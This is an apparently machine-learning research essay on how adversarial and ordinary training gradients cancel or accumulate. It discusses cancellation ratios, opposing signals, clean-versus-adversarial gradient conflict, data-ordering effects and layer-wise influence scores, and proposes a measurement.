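Ordinary training examples counteract each other, just as clean images counteract stored adversarial ones, so the weights move much less than they would if every example pushed them in the same direction. How much of an adversarial example's effect on the weights remains depends on the other examples in the same step, on later steps and on the layer.

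### Gross and net change

Suppose 100 examples each push one weight by 1 unit in a single step, 52 of them up and 48 down. The gross push is 100 and the net push is 4. The cancellation ratio is the gross push divided by the net push, which is 25 here. If all the examples pushed in the same direction, the ratio would be 1. If their directions were random, the net push and the ratio would both typically be about 10. For a whole layer, the gross push is calculated from the lengths of the gradients, and the net push from the distance the layer's weights moved.

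Steps can also cancel each other. Suppose the net push is up in six of ten such steps and down in the other four. The weight travels 40 units but ends 8 units from where it started, so cancellation between steps contributes a factor of 5. The overall ratio is 1,000/8, or 125, which is 25 times 5.

Now suppose the weight belongs to the linear classifier from the one-step analysis, is positive, and all 100 examples come under a maximum-norm attack. The attack pulls a positive weight down whatever the example's label. With a pull of 0.1 per example, the 52 upward pushes shrink to 0.9 each and the 48 downward pushes grow to 1.1 each. The gross push is 99.6, almost the same as before, but the net push is now 6 units downwards. The attack contributes a tenth as much to each gradient as the data do, but it reverses the direction in which the weight moves because its contributions all have the same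 sign.

If the model is equally unsure about every example, a positive weight shrinks whenever the average of $y\,x_j$ is smaller than the budget. Here the average is 0.04 and the budget is 0.1. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory consist of many weights on patterns this faint.

Random noise of the same size would add 0.1 to some pushes and subtract it from others. Over 100 examples, these changes typically sum to only about 1, so the weight would still rise. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little robustness to FGSM from training on random noise.

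An attack can also make it harder for a consistent signal to emerge from gradients that mostly cancel. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports an experiment on data with 80% label noise. In standard training, correctly labelled images had larger gradients than wrongly labelled ones at first, which helped the network learn the real classes. In PGD training, the two groups' gradients were almost equally large, and the network failed to converge. The paper suggests that unstable gradients from the wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones. This is plausible, but the sizes of the gradients alone don't show how much those from the wrong labels cancelled.

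### Opposing signals

Gradients that cancel can still affect the path of training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked which training images had the largest rise or fall in loss at each step. These images formed pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels. For example, one group showed planes against a bright blue sky, and the other showed other things against the same sky. A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second.

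A model with one weight shows why the balance matters. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the link between blue sky and the label "plane", so that a blue sky adds $10\theta$ to the score for "plane", and suppose half of the images with sky show planes. With logistic loss and $\theta = 0$, the planes contribute a gradient of −5 and the other images +5, so the average gradient is zero. But the curvature is +25 for both groups, so it doesn't cancel and the average is 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, training is unstable when the curvature exceeds 20, so the weight swings back and forth by growing amounts. A feature one-tenth as strong would have a curvature of only 0.25.

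Rosenfeld and Risteski saw this pattern in real networks. Training first reached a narrow valley where the opposing gradients balanced. As the valley became sharper, the losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions by growing amounts. The groups were a small part of the data, so the overall loss hardly changed at first, but eventually it spiked. The network then either relied less on the feature or jumped to a different region of weight space. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability.

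They found similar pairs in other image networks and in text models, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a new line. They sorted the images into groups by eye and did not formally define an opposing signal. However, they correctly predicted from their account that the network's class probabilities for a plain block of sky colour would first settle and then oscillate.

These experiments used only standard training. The swings may be weaker in adversarial training, because Feng and Paudice found that sharpness drifted downwards there, at least in small networks with squared loss.

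### Do clean and adversarial gradients conflict?

Some training methods add the clean loss to the adversarial one, so the two gradients from a single image can also work against each other. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure the conflict between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,\big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

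They prove an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the perturbation budget, because $\mu$ can't be larger than half of $\|g_a - g_c\|_2^2$, and for small budgets the difference between the gradients is roughly proportional to the budget. When they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from twos, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3.

The gradients can point in similar directions even as $\mu$ grows. In the earlier linear example with input (2, 0.1), weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a budget of 0.2, the angle between them is 6 degrees. Doubling the budget raises $\mu$ about fivefold but increases the angle to only 13 degrees.

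Xue and colleagues reduce the conflict by adding some of the clean gradient to the adversarial one until the angle between the sum and the clean gradient falls to a chosen limit. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they report 74.4% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 and 70.3% at 32/255. Quadrupling the budget should lower accuracy much more, so their PGD attack was probably too weak. Under a stronger version of PGD, accuracy was 63.0% and 44.6%, respectively. These results are therefore poor evidence that gradient conflict had limited robustness.

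Two other studies report much larger angles, but they compare the gradients of different losses. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, fine-tuned robust networks with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on differences between the clean and attacked predictions, as in TRADES. The gradients of these two terms had very low cosine similarity in the layers below the classifier. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, penalised differences between the internal representations of clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity between the gradients of this penalty and the classification losses stayed near zero during training.

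Such penalties measure only the gap between an image and its attacked version, so their gradients should resemble the correction that an attack adds to the clean gradient. In the linear example, the angle between this correction and the clean gradient is 73 degrees, but the angle between the full adversarial gradient and the clean gradient is only 6 degrees. A penalty's gradient can therefore have a low cosine with the clean gradient even when the full adversarial and clean gradients closely agree.

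Waseda and colleagues also report that the two gradients had opposite signs on more than 40% of the weights. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half, so this figure alone doesn't show severe conflict. Removing the conflict did not improve accuracy by itself. When they stopped the penalty from pulling clean representations towards attacked ones in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradients rose from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. Using separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, without this change, raised the two accuracies to 84.4% and 48.0%. Combining both changes raised them further, to 85.5% and 49.3%.

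In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compute three gradients for each minibatch: the gradient on clean images, the full gradient on attacked images, and a second full adversarial gradient taken after shifting the weights in a harmful direction. They try a small step along each and measure how the margins of the attacked images change. They then choose the combination of gradients that should improve those margins most. The coefficients add up to 1 but may be negative, and a larger radius $R$ allows more extreme combinations.

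Their method soon began subtracting some of the clean gradient in almost every minibatch. The update still usually pointed partly along the clean gradient, which is possible only because the adversarial gradients also point partly that way. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Its second column shows how much of the clean gradient the update contained, averaged over the last 50 of 200 epochs, where 1 is the amount in an ordinary clean step.

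| Radius $R$ | Clean part of the update | Minibatches with a negative clean part | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.732 | 0% | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| 1.0 | 0.270 | 0.92% | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| 1.2 | 0.145 | 22.28% | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

As the clean part shrank, accuracy rose under PGD but fell on clean images and under AutoAttack, so some of the gain was specific to PGD. At the largest radius, the clean part approached zero only late in training. The clean and adversarial gradients therefore partly agree and partly conflict, and the balance changes during training. These studies treat the network, or everything below its classifier, as a single block, so they don't show which layers cause the conflict.

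### From one epoch to the next

The corrections that training makes in response to attacks on an image can add up over many epochs only if those attacks stay similar. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). They saved a network after each of three consecutive epochs of adversarial training and used the saved versions to attack the network from the epoch that followed. Two measures of how well the examples transferred, one based on errors and the other on loss, were both above 0.93 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where 1 would mean that the examples had lost none of their strength. Examples from networks with different random initializations transferred less well.

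Zheng and colleagues then carried each image's perturbation over to the next epoch instead of starting again from the clean image, and added one attack step per epoch. After 40 epochs on MNIST, these perturbations raised the loss as much as a new 35-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, they matched a 12-step attack after ten epochs. Reusing perturbations in training gave comparable robustness on CIFAR-10 in about 2 hours instead of 33. Perturbations from the start of training were of little use later because the weights were still changing quickly, so they periodically discarded the stored perturbations and started again from the clean images.

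These results suggest that one image's corrections point in similar directions for several epochs and so accumulate, except early in training. They don't prove it, because a perturbation can keep fooling the network while the gradient it produces changes.

In linear models, the pulls on a weak weight add up only until it reaches zero. They then cancel as the weight swings around zero, although the swings still lower the margin under attack. In Sabelli's least-squares model, the net push dies out but the gross push does not, so the cancellation ratio should keep rising throughout training. Effects on predictions can cancel separately from effects on weights, because an example's influence on a test image may change sign during training.

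One conjecture is that training removes ordinary errors while adding adversarial ones. Adversarial training would then remove some adversarial examples but probably add others that its own attack doesn't look for, and the long-term result would depend on how quickly it does each. The conjecture isn't based on measurements of either rate. Counting adversarial examples wouldn't measure the rates, because in a continuous input space each example usually has infinitely many neighbours that also fool the network. Tracking robust accuracy under several different attacks during training would be a more practical test.

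### The order of the examples

If gradients did not depend on the weights, the order of the training examples would make no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. But each step changes the gradients of the examples that follow. Suppose plain SGD takes one step on example $a$ and one on example $b$, with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ and second-derivative matrices $H_a$ and $H_b$. Swapping the order changes the final weights by approximately

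$$\theta_{a,b} - \theta_{b,a} \;\approx\; \eta^2\,(H_b\, g_a - H_a\, g_b)$$

A single swap therefore has little effect when the learning rate $\eta$ is small. These differences have no consistent direction under random shuffling, but someone who chooses the order can make them add up.

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to push ReLU units towards permanently outputting zero by changing the order of unaltered, correctly labelled MNIST digits. They built a sequence of up to 100 images, choosing each one to reduce the sum of one layer's weights as much as possible, and put it at the front of the 60,000 training images. After five epochs, test accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for the normal order.

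This is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once. Moving 20 images to the front led to a 0.54-point drop, larger than the 0.26-point drop for 50 images, so random variation may account for part of the difference. They cite stronger earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which a single epoch with the data in a harmful order could sometimes undo training progress.

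Li and colleagues also shuffled 200 synthetic images, all with the same label, among the 60,000 real ones. These images were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the researchers built them from scratch to match a chosen harmful gradient. In most cases, accuracy was only about 86% to 88% after five epochs, although in some runs it recovered before the end. The effects of consistent harmful gradients from 0.3% of the data can therefore persist through many ordinary training steps, at least for a few epochs.

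Order could matter more in adversarial training. The formula assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights, but they do not at the kinks that Liu and colleagues described.

### Cancellation by layer

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, introduced the cancellation ratio to choose which layers to use for influence scores. For a set of weights $W$ and checkpoints $c$, they define it as

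$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c\, \big\|\nabla_W L(\theta_c, x_i, y_i)\big\|}{\sum_c \|W_{c+1} - W_c\|}$$

The ratio accounts for cancellation between examples and between training steps within a checkpoint interval. It does not account for cancellation over longer periods, because the denominator adds up the distances between consecutive checkpoints even if the weights later return to where they started.

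They measured it in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. A bias receives a gradient from every example, whereas a weight receives none when the unit feeding it is off. Excluding the word embeddings, only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters were biases, but they had the larger gross gradient. The biases moved a total distance of 0.74, compared with 4.37 for the weights.

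The sizes of these ratios are hard to interpret. Dividing the gross gradients that Yeh and colleagues report by the distances moved gives about 848,000 for the biases and 128,000 for the weights. Both are roughly 50 times the published ratios, so the published calculation probably included a scaling factor, such as the minibatch size, that the formula leaves out. With or without that factor, the ratio for the biases is 6.6 times the ratio for the weights.

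The next table compares the layers, excluding biases. To test each layer's influence scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples scored as most helpful or most harmful to a test prediction, then retrained the network. If the scores are good, the fourth column should be negative and the fifth positive.

| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Average cosine between two examples' gradients | Change in correct-class output without helpful examples | Change without harmful examples |
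|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

The later layers had more cancellation and gave worse scores. Yeh and colleagues suggest that these layers process different examples in similar ways, so the examples interfere with each other more. The cosines don't fit this explanation neatly. If many gradients of equal length have an average cosine of $c$, their cancellation ratio within one step is about $1/\sqrt{c}$. This gives 5.3 for the first layer and 2.1 for the last, so the first layer should have the most cancellation. The mismatch may arise partly because the cosines came from test examples, while the gradients of training examples must nearly cancel once the weights stop changing much. Differences in gradient length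 and cancellation between steps could also contribute.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute that the cancellation ratio is useful for choosing layers. They tested four language models, from RoBERTa-Large to the seven-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, on eight language tasks with artificial label noise. For each layer or group of layers, they removed the 30% of training examples with the worst influence scores, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, using ten random seeds. Layers with a high cancellation ratio did not reliably give poor scores, and attention layers in the middle of the models worked better than the first layers.

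The two studies measured the ratio differently. Vitel and Chhabra calculated it at a single checkpoint, because tracking each example's contribution during training would require minibatches of one. Their objection concerns using the ratio as a guide to useful influence scores. It does not affect the arithmetic of gross and net change, so the ratio can still describe how much the examples' contributions to a layer cancel out.

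Neither study used adversarial examples, which might produce a different pattern. In Mądry and colleagues' robust digit networks, for example, the output biases ended up very unequal. The updates to these biases must have had a lasting net effect, even though in the news classifier, updates to biases cancelled far more than updates to other parameters.

### A measurement that would settle the question

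No study appears to have measured the cancellation ratio during adversarial training. A small network trained with plain SGD would be enough for a first test. It should not use batch normalisation, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of its minibatch. Researchers could train the network separately on clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, using the same starting weights and example order each time.

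At regular intervals, researchers would take a random sample of 1,000 images and compute each image's clean and adversarial gradients in every layer. The difference between the two gradients is the correction due to the attack. They would then add up the lengths of the corrections and divide the total by the length of the corrections' vector sum, which would give a separate ratio for the attack. A ratio near 1 would mean the corrections accumulate, and one near 32 would mean they are no more aligned than random directions. A much higher ratio would mean they systematically cancel. Tracking the summed corrections from step to step would show how much of the effect lasts.

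Linear models suggest that corrections should accumulate while the network still relies on features that the attack can reverse, and cancel from step to step once those features have little weight left. They also suggest that pushes from images that share a feature but have different labels should cancel within each step throughout training. Deep networks may behave differently. The ratio alone also can't show whether an accumulated change makes a network more robust. Researchers could test whether it does by updating one layer with adversarial gradients and the rest with clean ones, repeating this for each layer, and comparing robust accuracy.
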